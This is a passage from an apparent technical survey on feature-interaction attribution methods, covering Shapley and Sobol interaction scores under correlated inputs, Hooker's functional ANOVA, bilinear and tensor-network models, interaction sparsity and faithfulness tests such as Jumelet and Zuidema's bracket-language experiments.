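| Pair score | x1 + x2 | x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient from the weights | 0 | 1 |
| Local term, baseline zero | 0 | x1·x2 |
| Local term, marginal | 0 | x1·x2 + ρ |
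| Local term, conditional | −ρ·(x1 + x2) | x1·x2 − ρ·(x1² + x2² − 1) |
| Variance share, marginal | ρ/(1 + ρ) | 1 |
| Variance share, conditional | −ρ | (1 − 3ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) |

At ρ = 0.9, the conditional shares are −0.90 for the sum and −0.79 for the product. These two values are not enough to tell which function multiplies its inputs.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove two theorems that explain the pattern. Their Theorem 2 includes the earlier result that the removal rules agree when features are independent. Under independence, a baseline at the feature means also agrees with the other rules if the function is linear in each feature separately. The theorem adds that if the function is linear overall, the marginal rule equals that baseline even when features are correlated.

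The proof for independent features replaces the average of each product with the product of the averages, which is valid only if the factors are independent. A bilinear layer with squares such as x2² is not linear in each feature, so using the feature means as the baseline gives different single-feature terms from the marginal rule. The pair terms still match, because squares don't contribute to them.

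Theorem 3 concerns the variance game. With independent features, a set's coefficient is the variance of its ANOVA term. With dependent features, covariances between terms are added. For a pair with terms f1, f2 and f12, the coefficient is

Var(f12) + 2·Cov(f1, f2) + 2·Cov(f1, f12) + 2·Cov(f2, f12)

The theorem covers the conditional rule, but the same algebra applies to marginal terms. For the additive function, the marginal rule gives an f12 of zero, and the whole false effect of 2ρ comes from the covariance of f1 and f2.

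For a model of Californian house prices, they find a negative coefficient for latitude and longitude under the marginal rule and interpret it as redundancy. A variance cannot be negative, so the sign must come from the covariances. The two coordinates are strongly correlated because California runs from north-west to south-east. We therefore can't tell from the coefficient whether the model combines them, although the local scores for the house near San Francisco suggest that it does.

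A Sobol estimator can also give either answer, depending on where its samples come from. Pick-freeze redraws inputs independently, so it would correctly give pair shares of 0 for the sum and 1 for the product, which describe the model on uncorrelated inputs. The nearest-neighbour estimator of Chatterjee and colleagues uses existing data and estimates the variance of the conditional mean. They define its interaction version for independent groups of inputs. Applying the same subtraction to correlated data would estimate the conditional row of the table, including the −ρ.

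### Synergy and redundancy

*InstaSHAP* interprets these signs. Under its definition, which uses the conditional rule, a feature set interacts if its ANOVA term has nonzero variance. The interaction is synergistic if the term's covariance with the output is positive and redundant if it is negative. These covariances equal the coefficients of the conditional variance game, because the covariance of f with its conditional mean equals the variance of that mean.

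*InstaSHAP* works through the example x + x·y, where x and y are standard normal with correlation ρ. The covariance for the pair is 1 − 4ρ², which is negative once ρ exceeds 0.5, even though the coefficient of x·y is always 1. According to the paper, when the covariance is negative, the information x and y share outweighs the information they provide only in combination.

These labels are reasonable as statements about prediction, but they do not describe the function's structure. The pure product counts as redundant when ρ is above 0.58, and the additive function counts as synergistic when ρ is negative because its share is −ρ.

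*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) gives a simple example of such false synergy. A student gets 4 points for doing the homework and 2 for attending a review session, with no interaction. If students who attend are less likely to have done the homework, that can hide the benefit of attending until we know who did the homework. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and their correlation is −0.5, attendance alone does not help predict points, but the two features together predict more than the sum of what each predicts alone. The paper separates this dependence effect from the surplus due to a real interaction, and shows that the two can cancel.

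Training an additive model is a safer check for interactions. *InstaSHAP* proves that when features are correlated, some additive functions, such as x1 + x2, have nonzero conditional interaction terms. Using a model that can fit any additive function avoids this false positive. On hourly bike rentals, an additive model had an error of 17.4 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for a model that allowed interactions among up to three features. Rentals follow a different daily pattern on workdays, so the hour and the type of day have to interact.

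The paper's example of redundancy is less clear. In data on forest cover, altitude and soil type are correlated and carry much of the same information about the tree species. An additive model reached 72.4 percent accuracy, and a model with interactions reached 82.2 percent. The data therefore seem to require interactions, but the difference in accuracy doesn't show that altitude and soil type are among the features that interact.

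### Decompositions built for dependent inputs

In 2007 Giles Hooker proposed a functional ANOVA for dependent inputs. It requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its features, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. A pair's term must therefore average zero given either feature alone. The single-feature terms may still be correlated with each other, so their covariance is no longer included in the pair's term.

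For x1 + x2, this gives two single-feature terms and a pair term of zero at every correlation short of ±1. For the product, the pair's term is

x1·x2 − ρ − [ρ/(1 + ρ²)]·(x1² + x2² − 2)

and its share of the variance is ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))². The share is 1 without correlation, 0.25 at ρ = 0.58 and 0.01 at ρ = 0.9. It reaches zero only at ±1, where one input determines the other and the product is ±x1². The decline is real in one sense, because an additive function can imitate the product better as the correlation grows.

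The correlated version of the running example, in which x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 and x3 is independent, shows the difference between the rules. The shares of the output's variance are:

| Features | Marginal | Conditional | Hooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | −0.65 | 0 |

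Under the conditional rule, x1 and x3 appear to have a large interaction, which a negative three-way term cancels in the total. Hooker's decomposition contains only the terms in the formula. The marginal shares are also correct here, but they can be wrong when the single-feature effects are correlated, as in the x1 + x2 example.

The result extends to any quadratic model for which Hooker's decomposition is unique and no product of two features reduces to a sum of single-feature effects on the data. Making a pair's term satisfy the condition only moves parts of that term into the constant and the two features' own terms. A pair therefore has a nonzero term exactly when its entry in Q is nonzero, though the term's size still depends on the data.

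*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition to earlier work by Stone and credits Chastaing and colleagues (2012), among others, with studying when the decomposition exists and is unique. Computing the decomposition has been harder, and *InstaSHAP* reports that full calculations are rare beyond a few dimensions.

Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit set of building blocks for continuous inputs. For a set S, each block is a product of Legendre polynomials, one per feature in S, divided by the joint density of those features. The product of a block and any function that omits one of its features averages to zero over the data, because the density in the average cancels the density in the block and the polynomial of the omitted feature then integrates to zero. One can then estimate the coefficients of the blocks from the model's outputs, for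 example by least squares.

The theory requires a bounded, box-shaped input region where the density is never zero, so every combination of values must be possible. That rules out the census data, in which nobody is both "never married" and a "husband". Ferrere and colleagues also leave the estimator's convergence rate to later work. In their experiments, single features and pairs often captured most of the variance.

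*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) extends the approach to categorical inputs, including handwritten digits reduced to black and white. In its explanation of the score for "3" on an image of an 8, the pixels on the left that close the loops count against "3". For tree ensembles, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes TreeHFD, an algorithm that estimates the decomposition from the trees and a data sample.

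### The missing test on trained networks

No published study appears to have compared Shapley or Sobol estimates with the interaction matrices of trained bilinear networks. The closest work calculates scores exactly or uses formulas with known answers. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) calculates pair interactions from models in tensor form. It evaluates all four combinations of the two features being present or absent, uses a polynomial to track how many other features are present, and combines the results using the chosen index's weights. Because it doesn't use sampling, it doesn't show how accurate sampled estimates are.

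Fumagalli and colleagues came closer by fitting a linear regression with the same terms as the formula that generated its data, including two products. They varied the correlation among four features, one of which was absent from the formula. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional rule gave the absent feature about as large an individual effect as the others. The fixed-baseline scores did not change with the correlation. However, the function was small and already known, and a trained network would have many more pairs, most of them probably weak.

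The digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues would suit a direct comparison. A researcher could take the difference between two class scores as the output, calculate Q from the weights, and run each estimator with a fixed baseline and a realistic number of model runs. Apart from rounding, any gap between the estimates and the scores calculated from Q would be estimation error. Repeating the comparison with marginal and conditional removal would measure how much correlations between pixels change the scores.

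## Interactions among three or more features

The pair scores match the weights only because a single bilinear layer has no interactions among three or more features. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, only the triple has a nonzero Möbius coefficient. An explanation limited to pairs still gives each pair a score of 1/2 under the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap, and 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor.

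### Where the pair scores come from

All three indices average the second difference for x1 and x2 over two contexts. This difference is 0 when x3 is absent and 1 when it is present, so the pair's score equals the index's weight on the context containing x3. The Shapley interaction index weights the two contexts equally, as does Faith-Shap when there are only three features. Shapley-Taylor gives smaller contexts more weight, with 2/3 on the empty one and 1/3 on the one containing x3.

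Faith-Shap's score of −1/6 for each single feature comes from the regression that defines the index. Call the single scores a and the pair scores b. They must add up to the full output of 1, so 3a + 3b = 1. The fit predicts a with one feature present and 2a + b, which equals a + 1/3, with two present. The true output is 0 in both cases, and the regression weights both equally, so the best fit is a = −1/6, with errors of −1/6 and +1/6. That makes b equal to 1/2.

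The pair scores are not entirely wrong. Under Friedman and Popescu's definition, x1 and x2 do interact in this product, because it is not a sum of a part without x1 and a part without x2. What the scores hide is that the pair does nothing without x3. Compare the function

h(x) = ½·(x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3) − ⅙·(x1 + x2 + x3)

which has no three-way term. At (1, 1, 1) it has the same Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap scores as the product, up to order 2. If x3 is missing, the product falls to 0 but h falls only to 1/6. Shapley-Taylor can tell these two functions apart, but it confuses the product with (x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3)/3.

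Larger interactions can also make pair scores zero. In the example from Tsai and colleagues, where 11 people share a task, suppose each pair subtracts 0.2 instead of 0.1. A group of five or six then earns 3, but the full group earns 11 − 0.2·55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor with highest order 2 gives every person and every pair a score of zero. The single scores are zero because nobody earns anything alone, and the 55 pair scores are zero because they are equal and must add up to the full group's zero.

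### Rules for sharing out a joint effect

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that only one method of scoring sets of every size meets four modest requirements. It gives each set its Möbius coefficient, which they call its synergy. The first two requirements are that the scores add up to the change in output and that a feature with no effect gets no credit. The third is that adding a function in which a set has no interaction leaves that set's score unchanged. The fourth is that a set scores zero if changing its features has no effect while all others stay at the baseline.

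Methods that stop at a lower order therefore differ only in how they divide the synergies of larger sets. The Shapley value divides a synergy equally among its features, and Shapley-Taylor divides it equally among the subsets of the highest allowed size. Integrated Hessians divides it according to the features' exponents. For x1·x2·x3, it assigns 2/9 of the product to each pair (counting both directions) and 1/9 to each single feature.

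For x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at (2, 2), the Shapley value credits the two features equally, which can look odd, whereas Integrated Gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a pair method, Sum of Powers, that also gives more credit to features with higher exponents. For x1²·x2·x3, it gives 3/8 of the output to each pair that includes x1 and 1/4 to the pair x2 and x3, whereas Shapley-Taylor would give each pair 1/3.

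Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that a linear method's scores for single monomials determine its scores for every analytic function (one that equals its own Taylor series near each point), provided that its scores for successive Taylor approximations converge to its scores for the function itself. In a polynomial network, the weights determine the monomials, and the attribution method adds only a rule for dividing each one. They think the choice of rule should depend on the explanation's goal.

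Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show what happens as the highest order rises. Their n-Shapley values start from the ordinary Shapley values at n = 1. Each step adds the Shapley interaction index for sets of the next size and corrects the smaller sets so that the total stays the same. For the triple product, the sequence is:

| Highest order n | Each single feature | Each pair | The triple |
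|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | – | – |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last step, the triple receives 1, each pair loses half that amount, and each single feature gains a sixth of it. The fractions −1/2 and 1/6 are Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence in number theory. At order 2, the n-Shapley values match Faith-Shap's only because there are three features. For a product of four features, n-Shapley values give each pair 1/3, while Faith-Shap gives it 0.3.

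Bordt and von Luxburg prove that once the explanation's order n reaches the size of the model's largest interaction, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree and return the model's own components. This holds under the marginal rule, and under the conditional rule if the features are independent. The agreement on pairs in quadratic models is the case n = 2. The order an explanation needs therefore depends on the model, and a user who picks 2 for readability may pick too low an order.

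To see how high the order goes in practice, they computed every component for several classifiers on small tabular datasets and averaged the components' orders, weighting each by the component's size. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a point using the most similar training examples, had a very high average order but was often less accurate than an additive model with no interactions. It is easy to explain by showing the neighbours, so high-order interactions do not always make a model hard to understand.

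### The same product with a different centre

The choice of centre can also turn a three-way product into pair effects. Suppose the three inputs are independent with mean 1 and variance 1, and write each as 1 + z, where z has mean zero. Then

x1·x2·x3 = 1 + z1 + z2 + z3 + z1·z2 + z1·z3 + z2·z3 + z1·z2·z3

Each of the seven terms after the constant has variance 1, so each has a Sobol index of 1/7. Single features account for three sevenths of the variance, pairs for another three sevenths, and the triple for only one seventh. With means of zero, the triple would account for all of the variance. With means of 3, its share falls to 1/271, or about 0.4 percent, and the single features account for about 90 percent.

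So a term's degree in the weights can differ from the order of its Sobol effect. The two also differ for x1⁴, which has degree 4 but involves only one feature. Local scores show the same mismatch. At (2, 2, 2), a baseline of 1 splits the output of 8 into a constant of 1 and seven terms of 1 each.

Only the triple's own term stays nonzero whatever the baseline, unless a feature equals its baseline value. Its Möbius coefficient is (x1 − b1)·(x2 − b2)·(x3 − b3). But this term takes the most model runs to isolate, and it contributes almost nothing to the variance when the means are large. An analyst could then fit the model's outputs very well with single features and pairs without discovering that the weights contain only a triple.

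### Degree doubles with every layer

Reading the weights also gets harder as layers are added. A second bilinear layer multiplies pairs of the first layer's quadratic outputs, so the result has degree 4. With L layers, the degree is up to 2^L. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) states more generally that the degree of a network with polynomial activations grows exponentially with depth.

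A polynomial of degree up to 4 in 512 inputs has C(516, 4) coefficients, or about 2.9 billion, for each output. At degree 8, which takes only three layers, the number is about 10^17. The layers have far fewer weights than this. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 hidden units has two matrices with about 525,000 weights in total, so two layers have roughly a million.

Reading the layers one at a time has the same problem. Suppose the first layer computes x1·x2 and passes x3 through unchanged, and the second layer multiplies these two values. The output is x1·x2·x3, so the first layer's interaction matrix shows an interaction between x1 and x2 even though the output has no separate x1·x2 term. A different network could multiply x2 by x3 first and then multiply the result by x1. The two networks compute the same function but have different interaction matrices at the first layer.

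Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues generalise the symmetric interaction matrix to describe the whole function. Every polynomial of degree n corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor, an array with n indices instead of the matrix's two. For a deep network, this array is too large to write out. A tensor network stores it as a set of small tensors, joined by sums over shared indices, as matrix multiplication joins two matrices. In a stack of bilinear layers, the small tensors are the layers themselves, so storage grows only linearly with depth.

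We can compute a single coefficient from the layers without building the array. The two-layer network unfolds into a tree with four input slots. The first layer runs twice, on two slots each, and the second layer multiplies the results. Normally all four slots receive the same input. To find the coefficient of x1·x2·x3, we instead use four separate inputs: x1 alone, x2 alone, x3 alone and the constant 1. These can be grouped into two pairs in three ways, and we run the tree once for each. If each layer's tensor is symmetric in its two inputs, the coefficient is eight times the sum of the three results. In the example, pairing x1 with x2 and x3 with the constant gives 1/8 and the other two groupings give zero, so the coefficient is 1.

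Each such query takes little compute at this depth, but a researcher must already know which coefficient to ask for. Finding the large ones among billions requires a search, as it does with input perturbation.

Low-rank storage can also be part of a model's design. *tensorFM* (Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict clicks on advertisements from categorical data. Directly evaluating all interactions up to order d among n columns takes time that grows as n^d. If the interaction strengths have a fixed low rank, the time grows in proportion to n.

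### χ-nets and the search for a simpler description

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) calls a stack of bilinear layers of this kind a χ-net. Each layer also receives a constant input, which allows lower-degree terms. The paper's algorithm looks for the directions between layers that matter to the network as a whole, in three steps.

1. **Orthogonalise.** Starting at the input, split each layer's tensor into a part with orthonormal rows and a remainder, and move the remainder into the next layer. The function doesn't change.
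2. **Diagonalise.** Starting at the output, calculate for each connection between layers a matrix that measures how much each hidden direction contributes to the full tensor. Its eigenvectors are the new hidden directions, sorted by importance.
3. **Truncate.** Drop the least important directions. A bound limits the resulting relative error in the full tensor.

The running time is proportional to the number of layers and to the fourth power of the hidden width, so depth is less of an obstacle than when each layer's eigenvectors had to be decomposed in turn. Memory is the main limit for wide models because memory use grows with the cube of the width.

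Dooms and colleagues applied the algorithm to a three-layer network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers with about 85 percent accuracy. They could remove about 70 percent of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90 percent with a small loss. Decomposing each layer separately had not revealed this. That method gave an effective dimension of 83 for the connection after the embedding and 229 for the last connection, while the whole-network method gave 2.1 and 5.7.

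The first two layers were also nearly linear. Interactions with the constant made up about 90 percent of the size of their interaction matrices, so these layers mostly added inputs rather than multiplying them. The network could have used terms of degree 8, but most of its multiplication happened in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace that layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if the network had one layer, and the leading eigenvectors looked like digits.

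This is encouraging, but it comes from one small model, and the near-linear start may be due to the task. χ-nets of one to four layers were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than comparable ReLU networks. Dooms and colleagues expect that deeper models may have complex interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

### Exact Shapley interactions from tensor networks

A tensor network can also compute exact Shapley interactions for n features without 2^n model runs. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* does this by interpolation, for functions in which each feature enters every term at most once. To score a pair, the method replaces every other feature with a mixture, t times "present" plus "absent". The second difference for the pair is then a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of t^s is the sum of the second differences over all contexts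 of size s. For x1 and x2 in the triple product, the polynomial is 0 + 1·t, because the second difference is 0 in the empty context and 1 in the context with x3. Averaging the two gives the Shapley interaction of 1/2.

A set of k features leaves n − k others, so n − k + 1 values of t determine the polynomial. The difference for a set of k features has 2^k parts, and the total is

2^k · (n − k + 1)

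evaluations of the tensor network. For one triple among ten features this is 64, compared with 1,024 for all combinations. For one pair among 50 features it is 196, compared with about 10^15.

Because of the condition on terms, the method does not apply directly to χ-nets, where the same input fills many slots and terms such as x1²·x2 are common. For other models, the method first trains a tensor network to approximate the model near the inputs of interest, and the scores are exact only for that network. If the network's output is within ε of the model's for every combination of features, the error in a score is at most 2^k·ε, so the guarantee weakens as the order k increases.

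In the experiments, the method's scores became much less accurate as the number of interacting features grew. For a neural network trained on the Diabetes dataset, the cosine similarity between the method's scores and the exact ones was 0.994 for single features, 0.637 for pairs and 0.143 for triples. A sampling method with 1,000 model runs did about as badly, with 0.980, 0.633 and 0.175. The absolute errors were small throughout, so the interactions among triples were probably tiny and their estimates mostly noise. Checking only the single-feature scores would not have revealed the problem.

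*Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) covers Shapley-Taylor scores of any fixed order. If the model and the background data distribution are both tensor trains, which are tensor networks arranged in a single chain, the weights of the Shapley-Taylor formula also form a tensor train. A computer with enough parallel processors can then calculate each score in a number of steps that grows only with the square of log n. For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, the same calculation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

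Their result extends *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025), which proved the equivalent for single features. Marzouk and colleagues also showed that, for networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, exact Shapley values remain hard to compute even if the depth is constant, but become tractable if the width is bounded.

Even tensor trains have two limitations. The number of scores still grows as n^k, and 1,000 features have about 166 million triples. The tensors in the chain must also stay small, but Hasegawa and Okada acknowledge that for general models the tensors' size may grow exponentially with the number of features. In that case, the difficulty is in writing the model in the required form rather than in calculating the scores.

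### Are large interactions rare?

Every practical search for high-order interactions assumes that few of them are large. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) found this in a range of trained networks, where most Möbius coefficients were close to zero. The same paper proved that sparsity follows from three conditions, which *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* restates:

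- the network has no interactions above some maximum order
- its average confidence never falls as more of the input becomes visible
- its confidence stays fairly stable when parts of the input are masked

Recent measurements also show that only a few interactions are large. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reports that image and language models averaged between 10 and 79 sizeable interactions per input, out of a possible 2,048, and that the number hardly changed with model size. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3 to 5 percent of interactions were enough to reproduce, with little error, a language model's outputs on all masked versions of a prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds that a small set of strong interactions dominates language models'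 predictions.

The evidence is good for small numbers of units. The 2,048 interactions come from about ten units per input. Half are AND terms, which are Möbius coefficients, and half are OR terms, which contribute if any feature in the set is present. There are only 1,024 masked inputs to explain, so many different combinations of terms fit the same outputs, and some will be sparser than others. Results for ten units are also weak evidence about 1,000 units, where nobody can list all the interactions to check.

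Sparsity also depends on how one writes the function. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) points out that an AND of d features is a single Möbius term but has 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients. The triple product has eight Fourier coefficients of size 1/8. An AND of ten features has 1,024, each smaller than 0.001, and a search for large Fourier coefficients, such as SPEX, would probably find none of them. Random masks that keep each feature half the time keep all ten together in only one of 1,024 runs on average. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues give formulas for converting Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients, but these formulas can't recover coefficients that the search missed.

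Parity, a function that flips its sign with every added feature, is the opposite case. It has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, but all its Möbius coefficients are nonzero, and for ten features the largest is 1,024. Parity also violates ProxySPEX's assumption that strong interactions contain smaller strong ones.

Trained networks may seldom compute parity, but redundancy is common in text. If a document states the answer in ten sentences, any one of which is enough for the model, then all 1,023 non-empty sets of those sentences have a Möbius coefficient of +1 or −1. A single OR term describes the same behaviour. Tsai and colleagues' example of 11 people is also simple but not sparse. Because a group needs at least two people to earn anything, all 2,036 groups of two or more have nonzero coefficients, and the full group's coefficient is −11. The example fails the second condition for sparsity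 because the group's earnings rise to 3 and then fall back to zero as it grows.

When large interactions are numerous or of high order, the estimates can be misleading as well as inadequate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on a checkerboard function, which alternates between 0 and 1 across a grid and consists of a single interaction among all the features it uses. When they used too few samples to average over absent features, the estimates showed lower-order effects that the function does not have. For a three-way checkerboard, these false effects disappeared as the number of samples grew towards a million. For a seven-way checkerboard, the estimates reliably showed a high-order interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples.

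## What faithfulness tests have found

*SAILS* (2026) uses a simpler substitute model to look for interactions. In simulations, a support vector machine often appeared to have interactions with every feature, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had learned them or the method had produced them.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the model it explains, not how plausible it looks. Tests of faithfulness differ in what they can prove.

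| Test | Procedure | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Use the scores to predict the model's output on new masked inputs | The scores reproduce the outputs for masks of that kind |
| Removal | Remove the top-ranked features and record how far the output moves | The ranking puts influential features first |
| Planted interactions | Build a function or dataset with known interactions and look for them in the scores | The method finds interactions of that kind |
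| Learned rules | Train a network on a task that requires a known rule and look for the rule in the scores | The scores reflect the rule, provided no shortcut solves the task |

Only the tests in the last two rows compare scores with known interactions. The MNIST test, in which an eigenvector matched a hidden picture, belongs in the last row. Sarpong and Commey mention another check, whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Methods that satisfy efficiency pass this check automatically, even if their individual scores are wrong.

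### Good predictions from the wrong interactions

In a prediction test, the researcher masks random features, runs the model, and compares its output with the sum of the scores for all sets of features still present. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the scores account for. Thies and colleagues used 1,000 random masks per test for the image-text model CLIP. The main results for SPEX and ProxySPEX also come from tests on masked inputs.

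The product x1·x2·x3 shows how little a high R² can prove. Let m1, m2 and m3 be 1 for features that are present and 0 for features that are absent, and keep each feature with probability 1/2. The best fit without a three-way term is

1/8 − ¼·(m1 + m2 + m3) + ½·(m1·m2 + m1·m3 + m2·m3)

The pairwise approximation has an R² of 6/7, or about 0.86, even though it contains three pair terms that are not in the product and lacks the product's only term. Faith-Shap is named for faithfulness in this predictive sense, but *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that its fit is exact only if the model has no interactions above the chosen order.

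Wrong interactions also lower R² only slightly when single features account for most of the variance. In the running example f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3, with means of 3 and variances of 1, the interaction of x2 and x3 accounts for 4/77 of the variance. A surrogate (a simpler function that stands in for the model) could get every single-feature effect right, assign an equally large interaction to x1 and x2 instead of x2 and x3, and still have an R² of 69/77, or about 0.90. Correlated inputs make the problem worse because, as *InstaSHAP* puts it, the information from either feature alone overshadows the interaction.

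Masks that produce inputs unlike real ones cause a different problem. Suppose a sentiment model adds 1 for each of four positive words but returns 0 when fewer than two words are visible, because its training data had no inputs that short. A surrogate with terms up to order 4 fits all 16 masks perfectly. It gives every pair a score of 2, every triple −3 and the full set 4. But if we replace words with other words instead of masking them, the model is purely additive. The surrogate describes the masked model correctly, so the error comes from the removal rule. Testing on more masks would not reveal it, since they have the same defect.

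*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by masking random tokens while training an eight-billion-parameter model, so that the model learns to treat a mask as a missing token. The masking has to be done during training, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

A more modest improvement is to report the fit of a surrogate separately from how well it recovers the true interactions. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) reports the surrogate's R² and the similarity between its interaction scores and the true ones, which are calculated by listing every mask where that is feasible. In one of the paper's comparisons, the surrogates that fitted better also recovered the interactions better, so a good fit is some evidence of good recovery. Listing every mask catches estimation errors, but not interactions that the masks themselves create.

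### Removal tests barely register interactions

The two main removal tests are comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction drops without the top-ranked features, and sufficiency, which measures how far it drops when only those features remain. Both tests use nothing from the explanation except its choice of top features. So an explanation that treats x2 and x3 as separate effects gets the same result as one that reports their interaction, if both rank the features in the same order.

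Oh ran such a test on a random forest that classifies wines. Replacing the top-ranked features with background values lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.155 with SHAP's ranking, 0.146 with the ranking from Oh's own method, which includes interactions, and 0.097 with a random ranking. When Oh ranked features only by their standalone effects, the drop was 0.145. The test could distinguish a sensible ranking from a random one, but including interactions made almost no difference.

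Researchers still use tests of this kind to compare interaction methods. *H-Sets* (2026), which presents a method for image classifiers, reports the method's faithfulness correlation. This test replaces random sets of features with baseline values and correlates the change in the model's logits with the average attribution of the replaced features. The same comparison includes Integrated Gradients, which produces no interaction scores, so a high correlation can't confirm that a method grouped the right features.

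Ranking scores by size can also hide errors in their sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a network with the effects of steering (directly strengthening or weakening a feature). In the paper's linear setting, the scores correlated at 0.256 with the features' importance and at −0.054 with the direction of their effects. The paper tested only single features. The sign of a single feature's score depends on two outputs, while the sign of a pair's interaction depends on four.

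### Networks that must have learned a grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, addressed the lack of ground truth by choosing tasks that leave a network little choice about which cues to use. They generated strings from a formal grammar, corrupted copies by changing a single symbol, and trained small networks to tell the two kinds apart. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy on training and test strings, which Jumelet and Zuidema take as strong evidence that they rely on the rules of the grammar rather than shortcuts. They call such a network a grey box, because the cues it must use are known from the task but how it uses them is not. Their main results are for LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time, and transformers gave similar results.

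For each symbol, they sort its interactions with the other symbols from lowest to highest and record the position of its correct partner on a scale from 0 to 1. Their metric, the average relative rank, is 1 if the correct partner always ranks highest and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest can be anything. When a zero vector replaced absent symbols, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.70. When the replacements came from well-formed strings, the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians all scored 1.00, while Archipelago scored 0.24. When they came from corrupted strings, both Shapley indices still scored 1.00, but Integrated Hessians fell to 0.31 and Archipelago rose to 1.00. The ranking of methods could therefore reverse depending on how absent symbols were replaced.

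The harder test used 15,000 strings of round and square brackets, up to 20 symbols long, in which every bracket must close in the right order. A network has to keep track of which brackets are still open. The tailored baseline replaces each bracket with one of the other type, so ([]) becomes [()].

| What replaces absent brackets | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
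| Zero vector | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.591 |
| Independent marginal draws | 0.876 | 0.881 | – |
| Joint marginal draws | 0.923 | 0.952 | – |
| Conditional draws | 0.989 | 0.991 | – |
| Tailored baseline | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.837 |

The first column uses the same network and index throughout, so the removal rule alone explains why recovery ranges from near chance to perfect. Integrated Hessians reached only 0.837 with the baseline that worked for the Shapley indices, which suggests a fault in Integrated Hessians itself. Archipelago never scored above 0.554.

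### Why conditional draws did well on brackets

Conditional draws do better than marginal ones on this test, although the algebra for correlated inputs shows that they can create interactions a function doesn't have. The test can't detect that error because the network has to compare matching brackets, and matching brackets also determine each other's type in the data. A score that reflected only this dependence would rank those pairs first too.

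The shortest strings, with one opening and one closing bracket, show that the result is stranger than it looks. Suppose a perfect classifier outputs 1 if the two brackets have the same type and 0 otherwise. For a well-formed string, the removal rules give:

| Removal rule | Neither present | One present | Both present | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
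| Joint marginal draws | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent marginal draws | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional draws | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three sizes follow the order of the published scores. Conditional draws should detect nothing, because they always complete the string correctly, so the output never changes. The same holds for longer strings if every draw is well-formed.

The score of 0.989 must therefore come from imperfect draws or from small differences in the network's confidence among well-formed strings. If one bracket slightly shifts that confidence, the conditional rule gives it an interaction with its partner, just as it gave a pair −0.5 for f(x1, x2) = x1 when x2 was a copy of x1. We can't tell from the ranks whether this happened, because a tiny score can rank as high as a large one.

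Marginal draws are also poorly suited to this language. The network trained only on well-formed strings and strings with one wrong bracket, but independent draws can put many errors into one string. Its perfect accuracy on the kinds of strings it trained on is weak evidence of how it handles strings with many errors. Draws can also rearrange the nesting. The outer brackets of ([]) match only because the inner ones do, so changing an inner bracket can change which brackets match. The tailored baseline preserves the nesting, which probably explains its perfect score.

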